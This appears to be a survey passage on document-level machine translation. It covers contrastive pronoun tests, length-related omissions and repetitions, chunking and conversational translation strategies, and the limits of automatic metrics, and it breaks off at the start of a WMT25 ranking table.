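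Toral and colleagues showed context to every rater, so their results can't isolate its effect. Läubli and colleagues isolated it by having the same kind of rater judge both sentences and documents. They also used only articles originally written in Chinese, which rules out translated source text as an explanation. Their study is therefore the more direct evidence against the premise that sentence scores add up to document quality. The translation system they tested is long obsolete, but their finding about how to evaluate still holds.

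### How a contrastive test works

Professional readers are expensive, and an overlap metric hardly reacts to one wrong pronoun. Researchers therefore built tests that consist only of sentences where context decides the answer. The best known is ContraPro, which Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, constructed from film subtitles as follows:

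1. Software searches for sentence pairs in which the English "it" corresponds to the German "er", "sie" or "es" and refers to an identifiable noun.
2. The builders draw 4,000 examples of each German pronoun at random, 12,000 in all.
3. They copy each human translation twice, replace the pronoun with each of the other two, and adjust any words that have to agree with it.
4. The system under test calculates how probable each of the three versions is, given the source and whatever context it can use.
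5. The answer counts as correct if the original version is the most probable.

In one example, "It could get tangled in your hair" follows a sentence about a bat. The German word for bat, "Fledermaus", is feminine, so the correct translation begins with "Sie". The translations with "Er" and "Es" are equally good German and are wrong only because "it" refers to the bat. The three translations share nearly all their words, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the pronoun.

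A system that saw one sentence at a time chose the right German pronoun for "it" in 44% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. It got 85% of the "es" examples right, 31% of the "sie" examples and 17% of the "er" examples. In its training data, "it" corresponded to "es" four times as often as to "sie", so "es" is the sensible guess without context. The best system with access to the previous sentence reached 60%, mostly by doing better on "er" and "sie". Its BLEU score was only 1.2 and 0.4 points higher than the single-sentence system's on two sets of WMT news.

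Voita and colleagues built similar tests for English–Russian, covering formality, names and two kinds of ellipsis. In the formality test, each passage appears in a consistently formal and a consistently informal version, and the wrong answer switches the form of address in the last sentence. A system that ignores context chooses the same last sentence both times, so it gets one of the two versions right and scores 50%.

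They compared a sentence-level system with one that takes its draft and revises it in the light of up to three earlier sentences.

| Test | Sentence by sentence | Revised with context |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.40 | 32.38 |
| Formality | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| Names | 45.9% | 58.1% |
| Ellipsis, word endings | 53.0% | 72.2% |
| Ellipsis, missing verb | 28.4% | 80.0% |

Judged by BLEU, the two would have seemed equal. For names, this is because consistently using one of two accepted spellings is as likely to make every mention differ from the reference as match it, so on average the score doesn't change.

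### Recognising a translation and producing it

In a contrastive test, the system ranks sentences that other people wrote instead of producing its own translation, which might differ from all of them. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (2016), which introduced an earlier set of such pairs, pointed out that a model can rank the correct version higher and still make the same type of error in its own output. A model can also rank the incorrect version higher without making that error in its own output. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, found that contrastive tests can produce false positives, and recommended building the pairs from machine output, which is closer to what a system would produce.

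Post and Junczys-Dowmunt showed how much the distinction can matter. They turned ContraPro into a generative test, in which the system produces its own translation of the passage and a program checks whether the output contains the correct pronoun and neither of the wrong ones. They then compared English–German systems that differed only in their training text.

| System | Ranks the right pronoun first | Produces the right pronoun |
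|---|---|---|
| Trained on single sentences | 50.0% | 33.2% |
| Trained on documents from all sources | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Trained on documents from back-translation only | 77.9% | 70.5% |

(The ranking column covers all 12,000 examples. The other covers only those where the noun is in an earlier sentence, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.)

The two document systems score almost equally when ranking translations, but they are 23 points apart when they have to translate. The weaker system mostly defaulted to the most common pronoun, "es". When the noun was in an earlier sentence, it produced "es" correctly 94% of the time, "sie" 30% and "er" 21%.

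In a further experiment, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt supplied the human translation up to the word before the pronoun and let the systems continue from there. The weaker system's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 72.2%, while the stronger one's rose only from 70.5% to 71.1%. The weaker system thus chose the right pronoun about as often as the stronger one after a human-written German beginning, but much less often after its own, which resembles exposure bias.

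The training data likely explains the difference. Back-translation starts from documents that people wrote in the target language and uses a machine only to create the source side, so the stronger system learned from German whose sentences were naturally connected. Parallel documents collected from the web may include machine translations, some presumably made one sentence at a time, and a system trained on those can learn to ignore context.

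The generative test is also flawed, because it penalises a good translation that avoids the pronoun and rewards one that uses the right pronoun to refer to a different noun. Small differences in score therefore mean little, though the researchers' spot checks supported the large ones.

### Language models with context

Language models train on running text, so one would expect them to use context better than these systems did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested 12 of them on hand-written pairs of English sentences. Each model received a French translation of the first sentence and had to choose which of two translations of the second fitted. The set had 200 items on pronouns and 200 on repeating the same word, with half of them reserved for the final test. Told to reason step by step, GPT-4o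 chose correctly in 97% of the final pronoun items and 96% of the final word-repetition items. A small translation model from the No Language Left Behind project scored 64% and 54%.

The pronoun figure needs some caution because GPT-4o scored 88% on the half used to develop the prompts. The other leading models also did worse on that half, so its items were probably harder. GPT-4o's average over both halves is 92.5%. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's best document systems had already reached 90% on the same 200 items by ranking, but produced the right pronoun in only about 61% of them. The progress is much clearer for word choice, where those systems had ranked at most 73.5% of items correctly.

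Reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the final pronoun items from 94% to 88%, and several small models also translated worse when told to reason first. Ataee and colleagues had the models translate the second sentence themselves, but scored the results with BLEU, COMET and similar metrics instead of counting correct pronouns. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's BLEU score on the pronoun items by 5 points, while its COMET score stayed at 0.91.

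A model that is highly accurate on each choice can still make errors in a long text. If a document has ten points where context decides the wording, and a model gets each right 97% of the time, it has a 26% chance of making at least one error. At 92.5%, the chance is 54%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better.

In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models translate WMT's literary documents in seven language pairs. The models translated either a segment (usually one sentence), a paragraph of about 200 words, or a document of up to about 2,000 words at a time. Another language model then marked errors in the translations and scored them from 0 to 100.

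| Model | Segment | Paragraph | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9 | 60.7 | 64.8 |

Every model scored 4 to 17 points higher on whole documents than on segments. BLEU computed over the documents again showed little of this improvement, rising by 1.4 points for GPT-5.2 and falling by 1.0 for GPT-4o.

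Because the models and texts stayed the same, harder source material can't explain the gain. Some of it may come from the judge preferring the smoother prose that results from translating a passage in one piece. The scores measure overall quality rather than the accuracy of pronouns or names, so they are only indirect evidence that the models used context correctly. Fiction, with its dialogue and recurring characters, probably also benefits more than instructions would. A model that translates 2,000 words at once also has more opportunity to leave some out.

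## What goes wrong as the input gets longer

A system can fail on a long input even if no sentence in it needs context from the others. Suppose a manual contains 200 unrelated safety warnings, and a system translates each one correctly on its own. Given the whole list at once, it may stop after the 120th warning, skip a few in the middle, or repeat one until it reaches its output limit. Translation models of the early 2020s made such errors on inputs of a few hundred words. Large language models are much more reliable, but how much of a long document they translate still depends on how the user divides it.

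### Why length alone causes errors

A translation system stops when it predicts an end marker. If it was trained on single sentences, the marker nearly always followed the first full stop, after a few dozen tokens. In a long text, the system may therefore stop early at any full stop. If the risk of stopping were 2% at each of the first 39 sentence endings, the system would reach the end of a forty-sentence report only 45% of the time.

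Training on sentences also gives the system few examples of later positions in a text. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a Transformer needs a position encoding to mark where each token is. In the older design, every position has its own encoding. If the training set has three texts, of 30, 60 and 500 tokens, the model is trained on positions 1 to 30 three times, positions 61 to 500 once, and later positions never. Most newer models encode the distance between tokens instead. This works better for unfamiliar lengths, but very long distances can be just as rare in training.

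A longer source also spreads attention over more tokens, although the system still needs to concentrate on the sentence it is translating. Attention weights always add up to 1. If the relevant source token has a raw score of s and the other n − 1 tokens score zero, its weight is

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

With s = 5, the relevant token gets 86% of the attention in a source of 25 tokens and 7% in one of 2,000. Real models can learn to give relevant tokens higher scores, but they have to do so at lengths that are rare in their training data.

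Longer outputs make exposure bias worse because they have more steps at which a mistake can occur and affect what follows. Once a system has repeated a passage, repeating it again may become the most probable continuation, and the output turns into a loop.

### Training on one length

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, first tested the effect of length in isolation, using a task that involves no language. They trained small Transformers to edit strings of zeros and ones, for example by copying or reversing them. The training strings had only 11 to 15 symbols. The copying model was always right on new strings of 11 to 15 symbols, always wrong on strings of 16 to 20, and right 63% of the time on strings of up to 10.

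They then sorted English–Czech sentence pairs by the length of the Czech side (1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 20, and so on up to 80) and trained a separate model on each group. Every model translated news sentences of all lengths. For each length of test sentence, the two best models were the one trained on that length and one trained on the full corpus. Models trained on short sentences produced translations that were too short. The model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced up to ten times too much text for the shortest sentences.

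Long sentences are also grammatically harder, and the corpus had far fewer of them. Variš and Bojar therefore built artificial training examples of 51 to 60 tokens by joining shorter sentences. Models trained on examples made from two or three sentences translated long sentences about as well as a model trained on real long sentences, so much of the difficulty came from the number of tokens alone. When each example joined six very short sentences, quality fell on test sentences of more than 40 tokens, perhaps because the model had never learned to connect words more than ten tokens apart.

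Systems trained on longer passages had a similar weakness. Zhang, Gu and colleagues report in *Addressing the Length Bias Challenge in Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* that document-level systems did much worse on inputs far shorter or longer than the maximum length in training.

### The same talks in longer pieces

Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2024), in *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, measured the effect on real documents, 52 TED talks translated from English into French. They cut each talk into single sentences or into pieces of about 256 to 2,048 tokens, translated each piece separately, and joined the results. Because they always scored the complete talk, only the length of the pieces varied. They tested a 600-million-parameter NLLB model and the 7-billion-parameter TowerBase. The BLEU scores below are averages over four years of test talks.

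| Length of piece | NLLB, BLEU | TowerBase, BLEU | TowerBase outputs with a long repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sentence | 43.1 | 41.2 | not reported |
| 256 tokens | 34.0 | 41.8 | 1% |
| 512 tokens | 14.9 | 40.8 | 5% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.6 | 35.6 | 30% |
| 2,048 tokens | not reported | 25.6 | 64% |

NLLB left text out, and at 512 tokens its translations were so short that BLEU's brevity penalty halved the score. TowerBase produced roughly the right amount of text, but at 2,048 tokens nearly two-thirds of its outputs repeated a sequence of ten or more words. A translation of normal length can therefore still be incomplete, since repeated text can take the place of missing sentences. TowerBase can accept 4,096 tokens, but its translation training used mostly isolated sentences.

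Fine-tuning on passages of up to 1,024 tokens helped both models, and for NLLB the mix of lengths mattered greatly. When Peng and colleagues spread the training lengths evenly instead of clustering them around a typical length, NLLB's score on 1,024-token pieces rose by 12.2 points. Keeping the clustered lengths but shifting the position numbers, so that NLLB was trained on every position equally often, raised the score by 7.8 points. Rarely trained positions were therefore a large part of NLLB's problem. The same shift made no significant difference to TowerBase, which encodes the distances between tokens. Even after fine-tuning, TowerBase lost about 8 BLEU points when the pieces grew from 1,600 to 2,048 tokens.

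Peng and colleagues also took 794 sentences from the final parts of long talks and translated each one seven times, in pieces of different lengths. Depending on the length, the sentences began on average between 66 and 1,477 tokens into their piece. TowerBase's COMET score on these sentences fell by 26 points out of 100 between average positions of 779 and 1,477 tokens. A later position always came with a longer piece, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the drop.

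The study covers one easy language pair and two models that are now old. Tan and colleagues found the opposite for newer language models, which translated passages of fiction of up to about 2,000 words better than single segments. This is probably because general-purpose models are trained on long texts. Length seems to do the most harm when the input is much longer than the examples from which a model learned to translate.

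### What language models leave out

Language models can still omit text without any sign of trouble. In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) had smaller chat models translate documents from WMT's 2024 test set. For the ten longest documents, translations made in a single request were clearly shorter than the references. Translating one paragraph at a time largely closed the gap, which suggests that the single-request translations left out content and were not just more concise.

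Models differ widely in how often they omit or truncate text. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audits English translations of Buddhist texts in Pali and closely examines those that drifted furthest. Omission or truncation was the most common major error in that set, with 52 cases, 48 of them from Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors of any kind. The Pali texts are highly repetitive and often abbreviate the repetitions themselves, so a model may be more likely to shorten them than it would a contract.

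Software can also treat an incomplete translation as complete. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) points out that a request can succeed technically and still return text that omits most of a multi-paragraph input. A system that retries only after a reported failure would miss the omission.

### One report, four procedures

In the engineer's forty-sentence report, "It" in sentence 31 ("It failed again.") refers to the pump mentioned in sentence 3. A user could have the report translated one sentence at a time, in four separate ten-sentence chunks, all at once, or over four turns of a conversation in which the earlier chunks and their translations stay visible.

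| Procedure | Context for sentence 31 | Risk of omission | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | none | lowest | terms and style may vary throughout |
| Separate chunks | none, since it opens the fourth chunk | low | terms may vary between chunks |
| Whole | the pump's introduction | highest, and rises with length | errors are harder to locate and repair |
| In turns | the pump's introduction and its German translation | low | more text to process; early mistakes stay visible |

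Sentence-by-sentence translation is still attractive for small models and large volumes of text. *TransBERT* (2026) compares it with whole-text translation on 1,000 life-science abstracts. Translating sentence by sentence was faster, and its output matched the length distribution of the originals more closely, partly because the whole-text translations contained repetition.

Hu and colleagues compared the other three procedures, using paragraphs as chunks. They also tried a variant of the conversation, called source-primed, in which the model receives the entire source document before translating the first paragraph. These are BLEU scores computed over whole documents:

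| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 20.8 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Separate paragraphs | 18.7 | 21.7 | 31.8 |
| In turns | 20.4 | 22.9 | 31.7 |
| In turns, full source first | 21.5 | 23.2 | 32.5 |

The source-primed conversation scored highest with all three models, though by only half a point with GPT-4o-mini. An ordinary conversation scored slightly lower than whole-document translation with two of the three, so for GPT-4o-mini, most of the benefit came from having access to the full source. The study had no human evaluation and no COMET scores for whole-document translation, because the researchers could not match the whole-document output to the source paragraphs.

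The benefit of turns also depended on the text. Another comparison added a few example translations to Llama's prompt. Turns scored 4.2 BLEU points higher than separate paragraphs on school exercises, whose short segments often make sense only together, but 2 points lower on social media posts.

Translating in a conversation takes more computation because each turn includes everything before it. For ten chunks of 400 tokens, with translations of the same length, the model receives 40,000 tokens in total instead of 4,000. Caching avoids most of the extra computation by letting the model reuse its results for earlier turns, which don't change.

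### Choosing where to cut

Chunks work best if the model has trained on chunks of similar length. The simplest method fills each chunk up to a limit, which can leave a tiny remainder. With a limit of 512 tokens, a 1,100-token document would give chunks of about 512, 512 and 76. *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, WMT 2026) uses a program that looks for cuts between sentences that keep every chunk between 256 and 512 tokens, which here might give three chunks of about 367. The program allows exceptions only if no such division exists. *Doc2FRC* applies it to both the training documents and the documents to be translated.

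A 7-billion-parameter Tower model fine-tuned on whole documents scored 34.4 document BLEU when it translated whole TED talks from English. A version fine-tuned on chunks scored 39.5 when it translated the talks in chunks, with the previous source chunk as context. Across both translation directions, the repetition rate was 13.6% for the first model and 1.1% for the second. Into English, the chunk-trained model scored 66.8 BLEU, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.7. It may have memorised some of the English talks to score that high, so the results from English are safer evidence.

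On news articles from a source outside the training data, chunking raised Tower's score from 37.7 to 41.9 but lowered a Qwen model's from 40.4 to 39.2. Cutting the articles into chunks of ten sentences, or filling each chunk up to a limit, worked as well as the new method. Models trained on whole documents also kept their terminology more consistent.

Using a stronger model can matter more than finding a better way to split the text. GPT-4.1 translated the English talks whole, without any special training, and scored 94.7 when a language model rated the translations from 0 to 100. The Tower model trained on chunks scored 86.3.

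### Agents and second drafts

Translation agents divide a document automatically and add a memory. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often choosing its next action. *Loong* (2026) describes one that translates a few sentences at a time, stores summaries and details of people and things as it goes, and retrieves whatever seems relevant to the next segment. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists another agent system for documents, AdaptiveMT, on the conference programme.

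It is unclear how much agent systems help on documents that a model can already handle in one request. In Wang and colleagues' tests on news articles, GPT-4.1-mini scored 44.7 BLEU alone, while two agent systems built on it, GRAFT and DELTA, scored 44.8 and 44.5. The three COMET scores were within 0.3 points of one another.

Agents may be more useful on longer texts, where they can check their work and redo parts of it. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) studies a related task, matching classical texts to existing translations passage by passage, and reports that an agent had an advantage on long documents. But the agent also made large errors, such as shifting the English for 63 consecutive segments of one text by one position.

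A second draft is another way to combine a view of the whole document with work on small parts. Tan and colleagues had language models translate literary documents whole and then revise their own drafts, either whole or one segment at a time. The reviser always had the full source and the full draft. These are the results after four rounds of revision, with quality scored from 0 to 100 by another language model:

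| Model | Revised by segment | Words changed | Revised whole | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.9 | 22% | −0.2 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.6 | 30% | +1.6 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.0 | 31% | +2.3 | 26% |

When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were asked to revise a whole translated document, they copied nearly all of it unchanged. GPT-5.2 revised just as thoroughly whether it worked on the whole document or one segment at a time, so this weakness may be disappearing. Tan and colleagues recommend translating the whole document first, then revising it segment by segment with a simple instruction to improve the translation.

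Revision is a poor way to fix omissions and other errors of meaning. Professional translators assessed more than a million words of these translations. For DeepSeek-V3, the simple instruction raised the overall human score by 7.8 points, but accuracy fell by 0.6. For GPT-5.2, the overall score rose by 5.6 and accuracy fell by 1.2. The gains came mainly from style, terminology and fluency. Revision may even make a missing sentence harder to notice, because the text around the gap reads more smoothly.

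### Reading a long text and translating all of it

Some language models now accept a million tokens of input, enough for several novels. For a report of a few pages and a leading model, submitting the whole document is often a good choice, as the results on fiction show.

A context window measures how much text a model can take in, but translation also requires an output about as long as the input. A model may need only one paragraph of a long report to answer a question about it, but to translate the report it has to cover every sentence once, in order, and keep track of what remains. The limits on input and output can also be very different. Qwen2.5 accepts 131,072 tokens but generates at most 8,192, so in one response it could translate only about a sixteenth of the longest text it can read.

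Wang, Ding and colleagues (*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, 2025) found that many open models increasingly left out or invented sentences as passages from books got longer, well before the models reached their maximum context. According to earlier work cited in *When Do Agents Help?*, the output length a model can reliably produce appears to depend on the lengths it produced in fine-tuning, and dividing a long task into parts restores reliability. In that study's own matching task, one request for a whole document used up the limit of 65,536 output tokens.

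A long context window is still useful when the output is short. In the source-primed conversation, the model has the entire report in context but translates only one paragraph per turn, and a program can check that the model has returned each translation before sending the next paragraph.

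## Automatic metrics outside their domain and beyond the sentence

Developers mostly rely on automatic metrics to judge translation quality. If a metric gives lower scores to medical abstracts or whole reports than to news sentences, either the translations are worse or the metric is less accurate on that kind of text. The metrics that agreed best with human raters at WMT in 2022 and 2023 were neural networks trained on human ratings, so they may be less accurate on text whose domain or length differs from their training data.

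### How a metric acquires a domain and a length

COMET starts from a pretrained multilingual language model, which turns the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each. A small network takes these vectors and combinations of them and predicts a score. Training reduces the average squared error:

loss = average of (predicted score − human score)²

Developers usually train a learned metric first on simple ratings of overall quality and then on MQM scores. Both come from earlier WMT campaigns, which for many years used mainly news. The training loss doesn't measure accuracy on text outside those campaigns. A translated medical abstract may contain a kind of error that was rare in the rated news, so the training data has few examples of how severely people judge it.

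COMET was trained on ratings from WMT, whose raters scored one segment at a time. In most years of that data a segment was one sentence, so COMET learned to score sentences. It also accepts at most 512 tokens for each of its three inputs, too few for an 800-word report. MetricX-24, a similar metric from Google, accepts 1,536 tokens for all its inputs combined.

### Ratings of medical abstracts

In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics task described trained metrics as robust to different domains, but the test domains recurred from year to year, so the metrics had often been trained on ratings of similar text. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested metrics on biomedical abstracts instead. They used translations submitted by 21 participants in a WMT biomedical task, covering 11 translation directions. Linguists with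 medical experience wrote new references, had them checked and corrected, and then marked the errors in the translations, which gave about 25,000 segment ratings.

The researchers measured agreement between metrics and raters with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A metric that orders every pair of translations as the raters do has a τ of 1, and one that orders them at random has a τ of about 0. A metric with a τ of 0.3 agrees with the raters on 65 of every 100 pairs.

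Comparing a metric's τ on news with its τ on medicine would be misleading, because τ also depends on how much the translations differ in quality. In the medical set, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data. Zouhar and colleagues therefore used the average τ of BLEU, chrF and TER (a metric that counts edits) as a baseline in each domain, and measured how much every other metric improved on it. Metrics trained on ratings improved on the baseline much less in medicine than on WMT text, and some fell below it. BERTScore, which compares word vectors from a pretrained model and uses no human ratings, did not show this decline.

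In further experiments, training COMET's underlying language model on more medical text did not improve COMET, though it did improve a version of BERTScore built on the same model. Adding medical ratings to COMET's training raised its τ from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. COMET had therefore lacked examples of rated medical translations more than it had lacked medical vocabulary. Even with 6,000 ratings, the gain was modest, at about two more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred.

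COMET still agreed with the raters on medical text more than any other metric tested, so switching to BLEU there would be a mistake. The study covers one unfamiliar domain and assumes that overlap metrics work equally well in every domain. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) reports that training another metric, Prism, on human ratings made it more accurate on an unseen test set with several domains. The two results are compatible if training on ratings helps in general but helps most in the domain the ratings came from.

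### Paragraphs at WMT25

When WMT moved to paragraphs, it ran a larger test. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics and language-model judges on segments that averaged about 100 words, which the organisers had chosen to be difficult. It reports how often each metric agreed with human raters on which of two translations of the same segment was better, and how well it agreed with them on which of two systems was better. The averages below cover the 14 language pairs with references, on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

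| Metric | Compares the translation with | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET (2022) | source and reference | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | source | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | source | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Control | nothing | 0.494 | 0.572 |

COMETKiwi, a widely used quality estimation metric, did worse on both measures than the control, a network that scores a translation without access to the source or the reference. At the segment level, chrF beat both COMET and the newest trained metrics, whereas earlier campaigns had found the opposite.

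Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the reversal. The segments were longer and harder than in previous years, but there were also fewer of them, and they covered a wider range of languages. Trained metrics lost their usual lead on this material, but the result does not establish that length was the reason.

The success of overlap metrics also depended on good references. Their agreement with raters on system quality was about 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones, while COMET's was only 0.04 lower. WMT (2026) planned to produce that year's references by correcting machine translations or generating them synthetically. The 2023 Prism study found that overlap metrics were inaccurate with machine-translated references. It also advised against using corrected machine output as references, so chrF's lead may not last.

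Metrics also handled some unusual failures badly. A few systems wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, and raters scored many of these translations near zero. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that raters had scored below 10 out of 100, using F1, which combines precision and recall. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, Claude 4 reached 73% and COMET reached 42%.

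### Giving missing sentences a score

A metric may also give too much credit to a translation that omits or invents text. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) paired an empty source and an empty reference with Chinese text, as if a system had produced the text from no input. Two trained metrics gave some of the longer passages scores near the middle of the range for real WMT entries. One of them also scored a barely trained system about as highly as those entries, although its output was almost entirely unreadable.

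Omissions inside a longer text are harder to detect. In their work on book-length translation, Wang and colleagues removed one or two sentences from translated documents short enough for MetricX-24 to process, and its scores did not reliably reflect the loss. Larger omissions do affect scores. When Kocmi and colleagues cut the last quarter off human translations of paragraphs, the average score from a large version of COMETKiwi fell from 0.55 to 0.45.

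Wang and colleagues' solution, SEGALE, adds a procedure around an existing metric:

1. **Segment.** A program splits the translated document into sentences.
2. **Align.** A second program converts source and target sentences into vectors that represent their meaning and finds the best match between the two texts in order. One sentence may match several. The program can also leave a sentence unmatched, at a set cost. If that cost is too high, it pairs unrelated sentences, and if it is too low, it discards good matches. SEGALE starts with a high cost and lowers it step by step. When the number of unmatched sentences jumps or the remaining matches become suspiciously close, it goes back one step.
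3. **Score.** The existing metric scores each matched pair or group.
4. **Account for gaps.** Every unmatched sentence, whether missing from the translation or added to it, receives the worst possible score, which is 0 for COMET and 25 for MetricX. SEGALE averages all the scores and reports the share of unmatched sentences separately.

Suppose a system translates 38 of the 40 sentences in the engineer's report, with an average COMET score of 0.88, and leaves out the other two.

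Gaps ignored: (38 × 0.88) / 38 = 0.88

Gaps counted: (38 × 0.88 + 2 × 0) / 40 = 0.836

A competing system that translates all 40 sentences with an average score of 0.86 loses the first comparison but wins the second. The penalty is crude because a missing "See below" lowers the score as much as a missing safety warning. The user can see from the separate figure, here 5% unmatched, that there is a gap to look for.

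To test the method, Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the sentences from WMT24 translations. COMET's τ was 0.349 with SEGALE, almost the same as with the correct alignment (0.352), but 0.218 with mwerSegmenter, an older tool that aligns a translation to the reference by matching words. SEGALE marked only 5.8% of sentences as unmatched, however, so it missed a good share of the omissions. The researchers also had to set the "human" score for each deleted sentence themselves, and they chose the worst possible value. The test therefore shows that SEGALE can find gaps, but not that readers would penalise them that heavily.

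On WMT25's paragraphs, a SEGALE version of MetricX agreed with raters slightly less than that year's reference-free MetricX did (0.654 against 0.681 at the system level), perhaps because ordinary metrics can already process text of that length. SEGALE also still scores each matched sentence by itself. If the report's thirty-first sentence uses "es" for the pump instead of "sie", SEGALE has no more information about the pump than a sentence-level metric does.

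### Planted errors that cross sentences

Dahan and colleagues tested whether giving metrics more context helps them detect such errors. They started with French, Spanish and German machine translations of English documents, which averaged 11 sentences. They then used a language model to introduce inconsistencies meant to leave each sentence acceptable on its own. In one French text, "la crise" became "la tourmente" at its second mention. Other changes switched between past tenses or replaced conjunctions with near-synonyms that weakened the argument.

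The researchers used each metric to score overlapping windows of one, three, six or nine sentences, then averaged the scores. A metric's accuracy is the percentage of documents in which the original scored higher than the altered version, so guessing gives 50%. The table gives the accuracy for one-sentence windows and then for nine-sentence windows.

| Metric | Inconsistent word | Inconsistent tense | Weakened conjunctions |
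|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (reference) | 79 → 79 | 66 → 68 | 77 → 76 |
| COMET (source and reference) | 64 → 56 | about 50 throughout | about 50 throughout |
| MetricX-24 (source and reference) | 82, then falling | 67 → 74 | 50 → 62 |
| COMETKiwi (source) | 38 → 58 | 32 → 52 | 34 → 50 |

BERTScore appears to do well, but it was just as accurate when given only one sentence, where the inconsistency is not visible. The reference contained the original word in 56% of cases and the substitute in under 5%, so BERTScore was mostly penalising a departure from the reference. It would also penalise a system that chose "tourmente" consistently from the start. COMETKiwi, which does not use a reference, improved with context, but only to roughly chance accuracy; without context, it more often scored the damaged version higher. MetricX-24 made some use of context for tenses and conjunctions.

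Longer windows made missing sentences harder to detect. With one sentence at a time, nearly all the metrics were at least 90% accurate on deleted, repeated or shuffled sentences, because each source sentence was paired with text that was not its translation. In a window of nine, the correct sentences diluted the error. The metrics also penalized harmless changes. When the researchers split a long sentence in two, COMET scored the unsplit version higher in 76% of documents with one-sentence windows and 89% with nine-sentence windows.

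Dahan and colleagues recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise. They left pronouns out of the metric comparison because the documents contained too few suitable examples, so the comparison did not test cases like the "es" in the engineer's report. Some of the planted tense errors also made a sentence wrong even without its context, especially in the output of the weaker of the two translation systems.

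### Language models as judges

A large language model can read the whole report at once, and its user can tell it to look for inconsistencies. One method, GEMBA-MQM, prompts a model to list errors in the style of MQM. In Dahan and colleagues' tests, it detected deleted sentences with 93% accuracy in windows of three sentences, but only 75% in windows of nine. Evidently, a model can accept long input without checking it carefully. However, the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that GEMBA's creators do not recommend for this purpose, and a better prompt might also have helped.

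LLM judges are more reliable at comparing systems than at scoring single translations. At WMT25, GPT-4.1 agreed most with raters about which system was better, but on individual segments it did slightly worse than the control that had no access to the source. As with BLEU, errors on single segments can cancel out over a whole test set, but this doesn't help a company decide whether a particular report is safe to publish.

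More recent automatic evaluators perform better. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes ORBIT, a set of evaluators built on language models. The strongest version located errors as well as expert annotators did, at about a twentieth of the cost, and ranked translations better than less expert human assessors did. The paper's new expert annotations cover English–Russian, though several of ORBIT's design principles carried over to five other language directions. Small models can also work well for comparing systems. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which a company can run on its own machines. The models' assessments of systems matched human judgements more closely than those of conventional neural metrics did. The findings paper for WMT's 2026 evaluation task, as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Compact open models are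 competitive quality evaluators".

The human annotations behind such comparisons are incomplete too. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators marked errors under a more detailed protocol, RATE. WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors these translators found. Another group, using the same ESA protocol as WMT, marked 52%, and two automatic systems marked between 33% and 44%. A judge that reports an error missing from WMT's annotations may therefore be right. These percentages do not show how many of the marked errors were false alarms.

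### Tuning a system to the metric

Developers often use metrics to build systems as well as to test them. They may train a model to produce translations that a metric rates highly, or have it generate several candidates and keep the one with the best score. A candidate's score is its true quality plus the metric's error:

score = quality + error

Choosing the candidate with the highest metric score favours good translations, but also those that the metric overrates. Suppose a system generates eight equally good translations of a sentence, and the metric's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The metric will overrate the winning candidate by about 4.3 points on average. If the developer then reports the same metric, those points will look like an improvement, although the translation is no better than the other seven.

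The most prominent case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from WMT25. For most language pairs, the organisers' automatic ranking combined five metrics: three trained ones and two language-model judges. The model came first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human raters placed it lower in most of them, as the selection below shows. (The human ranks include the reference translation as a competitor where there was one, and a range means that the raters' scores did not separate the systems.)

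| English to | Automatic rank | Human rank | Human score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
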